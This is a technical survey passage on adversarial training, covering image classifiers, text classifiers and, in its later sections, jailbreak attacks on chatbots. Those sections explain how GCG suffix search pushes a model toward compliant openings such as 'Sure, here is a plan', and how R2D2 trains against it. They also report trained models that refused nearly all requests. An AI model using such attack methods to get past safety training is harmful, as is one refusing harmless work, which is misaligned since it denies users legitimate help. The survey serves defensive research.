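Most of these accounts are compatible. Gradient alignment, PertAlign, epsilon overfitting and abnormal examples all measure the same curvature in the loss. An oversized filter could cause this curvature, and drift describes how the weights reach it. The proposals about variety and length are competing explanations of the random start's effect, but the experiments with PGD corners and strong noise show that neither is complete.

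The trigger and drift explanations predict different changes in the training loss. If the network learns to read triggers, it does so because this lowers the loss on FGSM examples. Pan measured no such fall and describes the weights as wandering. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed, its accuracy under FGSM doubled, which would normally come with a large fall in the loss. Accuracy under FGSM also rose in Pan's run. The two explanations could both be right if the weights first drift into the bent region without lowering the loss and training then exploits the bend. Testing this would require tracking the FGSM loss and the class patterns in the perturbations through the same collapse.

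Under all of these accounts, training can make the approximation it relies on inaccurate. FGSM came within about 5 percent of PGD's loss for more than twenty epochs, but this didn't predict whether it would in the next epoch. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders don't need strong attacks during training, which holds only as long as the parameters stay where the weak attack works. A second attack step doesn't guarantee that they will, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw both free training and two-step PGD training collapse at larger $\varepsilon$. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD prevented the collapse.

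The trainer therefore needs a separate check. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy dropped. With this check, plain FGSM training kept 38.86 percent accuracy under attack, but it reached only 71.14 percent on unchanged images because the run had to end early. The attack used for the check must also be strong enough. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy rose to 86 percent under a three-step attack while it fell under ten-step PGD.

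## Perturbed word embeddings in text classifiers, 2016 to 2021

FGSM and PGD both require inputs that can change by small amounts. Words are discrete, so the smallest change replaces a whole word, and the gradient at the original word may poorly predict the loss at the new one.

The perturbation set is harder to define for text than for images. Shifting every pixel of a photograph by 3 percent leaves its label unchanged, but changing "good" to "bad" in a one-line film review reverses the label. Some researchers therefore applied small continuous changes to word embeddings, while others searched over substitutions of real words.

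### A small ball around the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to classify reviews and articles. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$ and moved it a distance $\varepsilon$ in a single gradient step:

$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s;\theta)$$

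The network learns its own embeddings, so it can lower the robust loss just by making them longer. If all embeddings become 100 times as long and the next layer divides by 100, the predictions stay the same, but a change of length $\varepsilon$ has a hundredth of its former effect. The loss falls only because the ball has shrunk relative to the distances between words. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1 over the words of the training texts.

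They also used a variant called virtual adversarial training, in which the attacker tries to change the model's output as much as possible, whatever the correct label is. The inner problem maximizes this change, measured as the KL divergence between the output distributions on the original and perturbed embeddings. This needs no labels, so the network can also train on unlabelled text. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at zero perturbation, so its gradient is also zero there and the search has to start from a small random perturbation.

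On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the error rate fell from 7.39 percent to 6.21 with adversarial training and 5.91 with virtual adversarial training. Random noise of the same size, applied to labelled and unlabelled reviews, reduced it to 6.78 percent, about two fifths of the improvement from virtual adversarial training. "Bad" had been the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the embeddings, presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences, but it dropped to 19th or lower with these methods. However, on Rotten Tomatoes, which has short review snippets and few labelled examples, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9 to 19.1 percent.

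The perturbation ball was small compared with the distance between words. A normalized IMDB embedding has 256 coordinates and so a typical length of about 16, and $\varepsilon=5$ for the whole review worked well. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, a perturbation of this size moves each word by about 0.3. After training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.159, or about 9 units for two vectors of length 16, so replacing "great" with that neighbour would take the review outside the ball.

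Miyato and colleagues proposed the method exclusively as regularization, to reduce overfitting, and not as a defence. They wrote that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. Openly released chat models later made that access possible.

### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

By 2019, most text classifiers started from BERT or RoBERTa, large networks that had already learned from unlabelled text and needed only fine-tuning, a short further training on the task. The usual test was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought the min-max formula to this setting, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change to all the embeddings together. Like free training on images, FreeLB uses the parameter gradients that come with each attack step, but it averages them and updates the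 parameters once:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $X$ holds the embeddings, $\delta_0$ is random and $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps. On the GLUE tasks, $K$ is 2 or 3, so the network trains with $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, and also with $\delta_2$ when $K=3$. The average loss over these perturbations can't exceed the maximum over all allowed perturbations and may be well below it.

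FreeLB raised the GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Part of the gain depended on how it handled dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If the parts switched off change between attack steps, each step attacks a different network. On RTE, a small task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 85.6 percent without adversarial training, 87.1 percent with FreeLB when those parts changed between steps, and 88.1 percent when they stayed the same.

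Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, left the ordinary loss on unchanged text in place and added a penalty for outputs that change under small perturbations:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

For classification, $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The inner search takes one step from a random start and can change each embedding coordinate by at most $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. For a 100-token text in RoBERTa-large, which has 1,024-dimensional embeddings, this limits the L2 norm of the total perturbation to 0.0032, about a sixtieth of the 0.2 that FreeLB used on MNLI, a larger textual entailment task than RTE.

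On BERT-base, SMART raised accuracy from 84.5 to 85.6 percent on MNLI and from 63.5 to 71.2 percent on RTE. SMART combines an adversarial penalty with a second component that keeps each update from changing the model's outputs too much. With the second component alone, accuracy was 84.8 percent on MNLI and 70.8 percent on RTE. The adversarial penalty therefore accounts for most of the gain on MNLI, but the RTE gain hardly depends on it.

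Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the same kind of penalty to pre-training, where BERT learns to fill in missing words. A blank often has several good answers, so comparing the model with its own output makes more sense than comparing it with the original word. Their method, ALUM, also takes one step with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. They used it for the last 500,000 of a million training steps and compared the result with a BERT that trained normally for the same length of time. ALUM reached 85.8 percent on MNLI, compared with 85.0 for the longer-trained BERT and 84.5 for the standard one.

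All these gains are in accuracy on ordinary text, whereas adversarial training on images usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues said they were setting security aside to study generalization. Liu and colleagues suggested that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to natural data than perturbed images do. The small size of the perturbations may also help explain the difference, since a network can satisfy such a mild constraint without giving up useful features.

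Jiang et al. and Liu et al. also reported robustness, but on fixed test sets such as ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult sentence pairs. ALUM raised BERT-base's accuracy on the ANLI test set from 47.4 to 50.1 percent. Neither group searched for new examples that would fool the model it had trained.

### Training on substituted words

Researchers who worked with real words usually let the attacker replace each word with a similar one. TextFooler, an attack by Di Jin and colleagues (2019), deletes each word in turn to find which ones the classifier relies on, then replaces those with near-synonyms. It cut a BERT model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6 to 6.8 percent.

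If each of $N$ words has $M$ substitutes, the attacker has $(M+1)^N-1$ altered texts to choose from, so attacks use greedy search or other heuristics, which are slow. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their attack, A2T, took 5,988 seconds, partly because it ranks all the words with a single gradient computation instead of deleting each word in turn. A2T uses the gradient only to choose which words to try replacing first, and it still tests real substitutes.

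Attacks on text typically rely on other neural networks to propose or check substitute words, and Yoo and Qi reported that a single graphics processor lacked the memory to run such an attack and train BERT at the same time. They therefore generated the adversarial examples before each epoch, from 20 percent of the training texts. As a result, the examples were out of date for much of the epoch. The table gives attack success rates in percent on BERT before and after A2T training. SNLI is another task about whether one sentence follows from another, and PWWS and PSO are attacks that take their substitute words from dictionaries.

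| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from about 14 to 32 percent, assuming the attacks started only from correctly classified reviews, as is usual. On SNLI, adversarial training reduced A2T's success by more than two thirds but hardly affected the other attacks. This resembles the result of FGSM training on images, but these attacks differ both in the words they allow and in how well they search, so the table can't show whether a weak search or a narrow perturbation set explains the result.

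Yoo and Qi also tested the trained model on existing adversarial examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT. It correctly classified 94 percent of the TextFooler examples from IMDB, but a new TextFooler search against it succeeded 66 percent of the time. A good score on a fixed set of adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence of robustness. This also applies to the ANLI results for SMART and ALUM.

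A2T depended on other software to define its perturbation set. It took substitutes from "counter-fitted" word vectors, which a separate procedure had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Each substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and another network checked that the whole sentence stayed similar. A second version used words that a language model rated as likely in the context. Such words can change the sentence's meaning, and the classifier is then trained on a wrong label. This version lowered BERT's accuracy on unchanged SNLI examples from 90.3 to 87.9 percent, while the synonym version lowered it only to 90.2 percent.

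### Certificates for every combination

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) sought a robustness guarantee that covered every combination of allowed substitutions. They let each word be replaced by up to eight of its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, excluding any that made the text much less probable under a language model. An earlier attack had recomputed the permitted words after each substitution, which made the full set of allowed texts hard to define, so Jia and colleagues fixed a list for each position in the original text. The median IMDB review then had $10^{31}$ allowed versions, the number produced by about 32 words with eight substitutes each.

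Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each list of words with a box. For coordinate $j$ of the word at position $i$, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words $S(x,i)$:

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of $w$. The method then computes the range of values that each layer can produce from the ranges of the layer before, until it reaches an upper bound on the loss. Training minimizes a weighted sum of this bound and the ordinary loss. A box can contain far more than the words. If two substitutes have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), and a high loss there can prevent a certificate even though both words are harmless. Jia and colleagues reduced this waste by letting the network learn a transformation of the word vectors that makes the boxes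 fit more tightly.

Accuracy on adversarially chosen substitutions was as follows, in percent:

| Training | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 41 |
| Data augmentation | 35 | 71 |
| Certified | 75 | 75 |

Augmentation nearly matched certified training on SNLI, probably because the attacker could change only one short sentence, which has far fewer altered versions than a film review. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same kind of bound to character changes as well as synonym substitutions.

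These certificates came from small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes "structure-free" certificates that work with any model. One such method, SAFER, takes a vote over many copies of a text with randomly substituted words, but its accuracy on unchanged text could fall from 96 to 82 percent. The causal intervention paper certified 76.45 percent of IMDB reviews and 90.58 percent of Yelp reviews.

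### From changed embeddings to changed words

By 2021, many researchers believed that making a model stable under embedding changes also helped against changed words. Zhu and colleagues called their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one limited to text, because it can reach vectors that no text produces. But it can't leave its small ball, and a single substitution may lie outside. Robustness in the embedding space guarantees robustness to words only if the region $R(x)$ contains the embeddings of every permitted text $B(x)$:

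$$\phi(B(x))\subseteq R(x)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}L(\theta,\phi(\tilde x),y)\;\le\;\max_{v\in R(x)}L(\theta,v,y)$$

Jia and colleagues built their boxes to contain the embeddings of all allowed substitute words. The fixed balls of FreeLB, SMART and ALUM are not guaranteed to contain them, so any benefit against word substitution attacks had to come from generalization beyond the ball.

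In the FreeLB experiments, Zhu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings and measured how much the loss rose. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00030 after FreeLB training and 0.00051 after ordinary fine-tuning. This is evidence of stability near the original embeddings, but not of robustness to word changes, because no attack in the test changed a word.

A later comparison in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* found only small benefits. It used DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, with these accuracies in percent:

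| Training | Unchanged text | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.2 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 15.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| Augmentation with DeepWordBug examples | 87.1 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 37.4 |

DeepWordBug changes characters. ASCC (2021) searches the convex hull of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. That region meets the condition above, but a heuristic search may miss the maximum loss within it. Against TextFooler, ASCC did slightly worse than ordinary training.

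Some training runs in the same study appeared far more robust. When embedding PGD also normalized the gradients, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 58.0 percent. But the model had become almost 100 percent confident in nearly every answer, so substituting a word hardly changed the probabilities that the attack uses to find important words. Rescaling the logits before the search made those changes large enough to use again, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

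## Searching over discrete prompts: what the inner problem becomes, 2023

Each film review has one correct label, and researchers attacking film-review classifiers mostly replaced words with similar ones from a list. By 2023, researchers were attacking chatbots, which answer any prompt in free text. The min-max formula can still describe adversarial training for a chatbot, and the assumptions of Danskin's theorem are less of a problem than they are for an image classifier. But nobody can search the space of prompts thoroughly, and it is unclear which prompts the search should include.

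### The attacker's problem

Let $x$ be a harmful request that the model refuses, and let the attacker add $m$ tokens to the end of it. The attacker first fixes a target $t$, usually a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is a plan", and then looks for the suffix $s$ that makes the target most likely:

$$\max_{s\in\mathcal{V}^m}\;\log p_\theta(t\mid x\oplus s)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The probability of the target is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the target tokens before it. If a three-token target has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18.

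Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the problem in this form, with the sign reversed, and call it a token-level attack. In a prompt-level attack, a person or another model rewrites the whole request, for example as a scene in a play. The objective is the same, but the candidates are the rewrites that person or model can produce.

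The trainer then updates the model on the attacked prompt, making a refusal more likely and the target less likely. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker in image training maximizes the loss on the right answer, whichever wrong answer results, while a chatbot's attacker seeks one particular wrong answer. The chatbot's attacker presumably has a specific target because a prompt that only makes a refusal unlikely may get nonsense in reply.

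### How many prompts there are

Many of the early experiments used LLaMA, a family of open models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 20-token suffix therefore has $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible values. By comparison, the film reviews that Jia and colleagues certified had a median of $10^{31}$ allowed versions.

An attacker can search only a tiny part of this space. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) allowed their attacker 513,000 model evaluations across two models. If every evaluation had tested a new suffix, the search would have covered about one suffix in $10^{84}$.

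A large search space isn't necessarily hard to search. At $\varepsilon=8$, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives the attacker as many as $10^{3780}$ altered images, yet seven gradient steps are enough to find a damaging one. This works because a small change to an image has a small and fairly predictable effect on the loss. Prompts can't be changed by such small amounts, so the gradient is less reliable for searching over them.

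### GCG as an optimizer

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient anyway, but only to draw up a shortlist. Changing one token of a 20-token suffix gives about 640,000 possible new suffixes, so testing them all would use more than the entire budget above on the first step. The gradient of the target's log-probability gives a cheap estimate instead. If $g_i$ is that gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then replacing token $v$ with token $w$ should change the log-probability by about

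$$g_i\cdot(e_w-e_v)$$

where $e_v$ and $e_w$ are the two embeddings. This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, applied to a much longer jump. GCG therefore doesn't trust the estimate. It draws some replacements from those with good estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the best true value.

Suppose three replacements have estimated gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and true gains of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Choosing the one with the highest estimate would make the attack worse. If all three are on the shortlist, comparing their true gains identifies the third as the best. If only the first two are on it, the best available gain is 0.1.

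The checking makes GCG slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, that one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand training updates, each on eight freshly attacked prompts, would take 111 days on one processor. PGD training on images, by contrast, needs about eight gradient computations per update.

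GCG nevertheless works. In tests by Jain and colleagues, it raised the attack success rate on Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, from about 5 to 79 percent. GCG tries only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, so either successful suffixes are common or the gradient is a useful guide, and probably both are true. If successful suffixes are common, training the model to resist the one GCG found leaves many others.

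Several of Jain and colleagues' results also show how far the search is from a maximum. One defence rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it caught every GCG suffix on most of the models tested. They then gave GCG low perplexity as a second goal. As they increased the weight on this goal, the attack soon did worse than the harmful request with no suffix. They remark that an optimizer working on images would be expected to satisfy both goals quickly.

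In the same experiment, at one weight, suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens succeeded in 34, 52 and 32 percent of cases. A thorough search should do about as well with 20 tokens as with 10, since it can fill the extra positions with harmless tokens. But a longer suffix also has more possible versions, and a search with a fixed amount of compute covers a smaller share of them. An image attacker doesn't face this trade-off, because a gradient step takes the same compute in a larger ball.

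Prompts that look identical can also have different effects. Jain and colleagues randomly split some tokens into smaller ones, as when "studying" becomes "study" and "ing". The characters stayed the same, but the attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79 to 52 percent.

Earlier text attacks were weaker still. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that these attacks usually missed adversarial inputs that brute force had shown to exist. *Position*, a later paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), described discrete search over prompts as close to random search. It added that human experts often produce the best attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers had outperformed people. "Close to random" seems too strong for a method that takes Vicuna from 5 to 79 percent, but the weakness of automated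 attacks relative to human ones is a serious problem for adversarial training, which needs an attacker that can run inside the training loop.

### Danskin's theorem on a finite set

Danskin's theorem still applies when the prompts are discrete, because a finite set of prompts is compact and the loss on each prompt has a continuous gradient in $\theta$. The trainer never differentiates with respect to the prompt, so the prompt doesn't need to be continuous. LLaMA's activation function is smooth, so the model satisfies the theorem's continuity condition better than the ReLU image classifiers to which Mądry and colleagues applied it.

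A finite set even makes the result elementary when one prompt is strictly the worst. Let its loss exceed every other prompt's by at least $m$, and suppose no loss changes by more than $G$ per unit of distance in the parameters. A step of length $r$ changes each loss by at most $Gr$, so the same prompt remains the worst as long as

$$2Gr<m$$

Within that distance, the robust loss equals the loss on that one prompt, and a short enough gradient step lowers it. The worst prompt stays the same until another prompt has a higher loss, whereas in the continuous example $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ the worst attack moved with every change in $\theta$.

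When $m$ is small, the guarantee covers only short steps. With $m=0.01$ and $G=10$, they must be shorter than 0.0005. Even if only one suffix in $10^{60}$ came within 0.01 of the maximum, there would still be $10^{30}$ of them, so the near-ties that make short steps necessary for image classifiers are likely here too.

The theorem also assumes that attacker and trainer use the same loss, which holds if the trainer only lowers the probability of the target. If the trainer also raises the probability of a refusal, the losses differ, as in Robey and colleagues' BETA training. When the attacker chooses from a finite set of prompts, small parameter changes don't alter its choice except at ties, so treating the attack as fixed introduces no first-order error away from them. At a tie, the trainer's loss can jump. Suppose two prompts make the target almost equally likely and the attacker picks the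 first, but the model's loss on the refusal is 1.0 for the first and 2.5 for the second. An update that makes the target slightly less likely after the first prompt causes the attacker to switch to the second, and the trainer's loss rises from 1.0 to 2.5 even though it has hardly changed on either prompt.

The theorem requires the worst prompt itself, which the search can't supply. When attacks are continuous, a nearly worst one can be good enough. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training with approximate maximizers converges if, among other things, the loss is strongly concave in the input within a small ball around each example. Strong concavity is undefined for prompts, because it depends on the loss at points between two inputs, and there are no such points between two prompts.

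A request wrapped in fiction and the same request followed by a string of odd characters might have losses of 3.00 and 2.99, but their parameter gradients need not be related. If the gradients are perpendicular, a small step that corrects the model on the first prompt has no first-order effect on the second, so the robust loss stays at 2.99. If the gradients conflict, the step makes the model more vulnerable to the second prompt.

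### Prompts the search never visits

Suppose that a model either refuses a request or complies with it, and let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that it refuses. The search finds one prompt and misses another. One training update then has these effects:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited prompt | 1.0 | 0.2 | 37% → 82% |
| Unvisited prompt | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.0% → 4.5% |

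Measured with the same search, the worst loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2, but the true worst loss has risen from 3.0 to 3.1, so the search now underestimates it by 2.9 instead of 2.0. For instance, the update might have taught the model to refuse any request that ends in odd characters, while making it slightly more willing to answer requests that read like ordinary prose.

The model has become safer on the prompt the search visited, but the search never reached the other prompt. The measurement can therefore be wrong even when no gradient is misleading, which distinguishes this failure from gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' fallback argument applies the theorem to a subset of the attacks, so it covers only the prompts in that subset, and a heuristic search provides no control over the rest.

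Some bad prompts are hard for GCG to reach because it compares suffixes that differ in one token. If two tokens together raise the loss from 0.5 to 3.0 but neither has any effect alone, nothing guides the search towards the pair. Liang and colleagues give a continuous example in which the attacker maximizes $\max(x',0)^2$ for $x'$ between −1 and 1. The slope at 0 is zero, so a gradient search that starts there stays there, although the maximum is at 1.

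Training on visited prompts can still help with unvisited ones. A small gradient step on one prompt also lowers the loss on another if their gradients have a positive dot product, which is plausible when the right reply to both is the same refusal. Recent evidence on how far this helps is mixed. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) credit adversarial training with real gains but report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to requests translated into another language or put into the past tense. These requests are ordinary sentences, which are much easier for a person to write than a GCG suffix.

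Hu and colleagues divide the remaining error into two parts. The first comes from failing to find the worst perturbation of a training example, and the second from training examples that poorly represent the range of real prompts. They assign attacks that translate a request or put it in the past tense to the second part. But which part an attack belongs to depends on the perturbation set. A past-tense request is a new example missing from the training data if the attacker may only add a suffix, and an attack the search failed to find if the attacker may rewrite the request.

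### A perturbation set without a boundary

Small changes to an image's pixels don't change the correct answer, but no similar set of changes exists for prompts. A few added words can turn "How do I kill" into a question about a frozen computer program, which a model would be wrong to refuse. Other additions can turn a harmless question into a harmful one. Limiting the number of added tokens doesn't solve this, because a single "not" may reverse an instruction.

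This also rules out the kind of certificate that Jia and colleagues computed. They could require the same label for every combination of substitutes because they had kept the lists of substitutes short. A certificate over all 20-token suffixes would require the model to refuse every request that a suffix could produce, including harmless ones.

Researchers therefore mostly dropped the requirement that the attacker preserve the meaning of the input. Mazeika and colleagues contrast the two problems. In the older one, the attacker makes bounded changes that preserve meaning, and training makes the model smoother. In the newer one, the attacker may write any prompt at all, and training restricts what the model can output. Hu and colleagues call the new requirement output safety. In its purest form it reads

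$$\min_\theta\;\max_{z}\;\Pr\nolimits_\theta\big[\text{harmful output}\mid z\big]$$

where $z$ ranges over every possible prompt. The original request has disappeared from the formula, and so has the average over examples, because the set of attacks is the same whatever request the attacker starts from.

A model that refuses everything solves this problem perfectly. The image formula has no such trivial solution, since a network that gives every image the same label mislabels most of them. Chatbot training therefore needs a second loss term that rewards good answers to harmless requests. The min-max formula doesn't specify how to balance the two terms, so that is a matter of judgement.

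Rando and colleagues regard the lack of a limit on prompts as a main reason why progress on language models is hard to measure. Resistance to small pixel changes let researchers compare methods for image classifiers, and it was necessary for security, though not sufficient. For language models, it is unclear even what counts as an attack. For example, a prompt can make a model output a harmful text by asking it to repeat that text, but the prompt's author already had it.

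Jain and colleagues proposed limiting computation instead, measured in model evaluations. They argued that nobody inspects a chatbot's inputs, so an attacker gains little by keeping a change inconspicuous, and that the real limit on attackers is the computation the search requires. Counting evaluations is a sensible way to compare optimizers, but it has a weakness as a definition of the perturbation set, because a prompt that took 500,000 evaluations to find can be copied without repeating the search. Jain and colleagues themselves note that attackers can craft suffixes on open models and use them against commercial ones.

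In practice, the attack chosen for training determines the set of prompts. Fu and Wang define the search space of jailbreak prompts in this way, by the attacks in use. A trainer who switches to a weaker attack therefore has a smaller set to defend against, and will report better robustness for the same model.

### The opening and the answer

Even an exact search would find the prompt that makes a set opening most likely, while the trainer wants to prevent harmful answers. The probability of harm is a sum over all of them:

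$$H(\theta,z)=\sum_{y\,:\,y\text{ is harmful}}p_\theta(y\mid z)$$

No attacker can compute this sum, so the search needs a surrogate. Carlini and colleagues explain that a fixed opening is much easier to work with because the model can score it in a single forward pass. To judge a complete answer, the attacker must first generate it token by token and then backpropagate through every step. Carlini and colleagues also found that a model that began harmfully usually continued that way, so the opening was a reasonable surrogate.

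For image classifiers, a low enough cross-entropy rules out a wrong label, but for language models, a low probability of one opening does not rule out a harmful answer. Suppose that a model begins its answer with "Sure, here is" 20 percent of the time and with "Of course" 60 percent of the time, and that a harmful answer follows in both cases. If training against the first opening reduces its probability to 0.1 percent and the probability of the second rises to 80 percent, the attacker's objective falls sharply, but the probability of a harmful answer, $H$, rises from 80 to 80.1 percent.

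The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when an attack meets the search objective without causing harm. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, where success meant that a toxic phrase appeared in the output, the model produced the phrase and then added that it was only joking. If an attack elicits only the opening, the search still counts it as a success, and the trainer uses an update on a prompt that did no harm.

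Final scores also depend on how success is judged. Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues compared this and other methods with human judgements of about 600 answers. Phrase matching agreed with people in 70 percent of cases, a GPT-4 judge in 88 percent, and their own trained classifier in 93 percent. On answers that open with a refusal but then give the harmful content, phrase matching was right only 45 percent of the time and the trained classifier 96 percent. They also found that changing the number of tokens the model generates could shift a phrase-matching success rate by up to 30 percent, which makes many early results hard to compare.

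The problem remains even with a better judge. Rando and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judge too, and that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. A defence that filters outputs with a model resembling the judge may also score almost perfectly while missing the same cases as the judge.

### An early attempt at training

Jain and colleagues tested adversarial training in September 2023 without solving the inner problem. Crafting one attack string could take hours, even on several graphics processors, so they used harmful prompts that people had written during earlier safety testing. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Alpaca instruction data. In 20 percent of cases, they replaced the ordinary instruction with one of these prompts and trained the model to refuse it. In a second run, they trained the finished Alpaca model for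 500 more steps on the same mixture.

The table gives success rates for harmful requests with and without a GCG suffix. The quality score is the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with those of a reference model.

| Starting model | Share of harmful prompts | Quality | Success without suffix | Success with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0 | 48.5% | 95% | 96% |
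| LLaMA | 20% | 45.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 47.4% | 89% | 95% |

Training made almost no difference to the attacked requests. Jain and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the model had never been trained on prompts made by an optimizer. But even after training on refusals, both models complied with around nine in ten harmful requests that carried no suffix (fourth column), which suggests a more basic failure, that they had hardly learned to refuse. With success rates starting at 95 percent, there was also little room for an attack to show any effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what training against a strong search could achieve.

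A second version of the method also lowered the probability of the harmful answers recorded in the data. The model then replied to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". Jain and colleagues reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10 and then 5 percent, but the model still repeated a single token in reply to almost everything, so they reported no robustness figures for this version. Training on harmful prompts alone had quickly produced a model that refused harmless requests as well, which the output-safety formula allows.

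They also pointed to a difficulty with ordinary instructions, which made up most of the data. Image training attacks every example, but there is no obvious way to attack a request for a recipe, because the model should answer it with or without a jailbreak suffix. The attack therefore applies only to the harmful share of the data, and the rest serves to keep the model useful.

Jain and colleagues concluded that adversarial training at scale was unappealing for language models as long as attacks required so much computation, and that it would need a strong, efficient optimizer. Faster text optimizers existed, but they were too weak to break chatbots. In 2024, R2D2 became the first method to run GCG itself inside the training loop.

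## Training against GCG suffixes: R2D2, 2024

In February 2024, five months after Jain and colleagues' attempt, Mazeika and colleagues trained a chat model against GCG suffixes that they kept re-optimizing as the model changed. They called the method Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) and published it with HarmBench, the benchmark they used to test it. Xhonneux and colleagues call R2D2 the first adversarial training algorithm to improve language models' robustness against various attacks. R2D2 stopped nearly all suffix attacks, but many attacks that reworded the harmful request still worked, and the model refused many harmless requests.

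### A pool of unfinished attacks

Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG because it was the most effective attack they had against robust models such as Llama 2. Each attack took 20 minutes, so generating eight new ones for each of 500 updates would have taken eight A100 processors about a week. To reduce this time, they adapted a method from free training on images, which starts each attack from a perturbation left over from an earlier step. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them a little at a time. Each attack has its own target, the words it tries to make the model begin its reply with.

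1. Draw 8 of the 180 attacks at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the current model and from the stored version, and store the result.
3. Compute the losses on these 8 prompts and on ordinary conversations, and update the parameters.
4. After every 50 updates, restart 20 percent of the pool from scratch.

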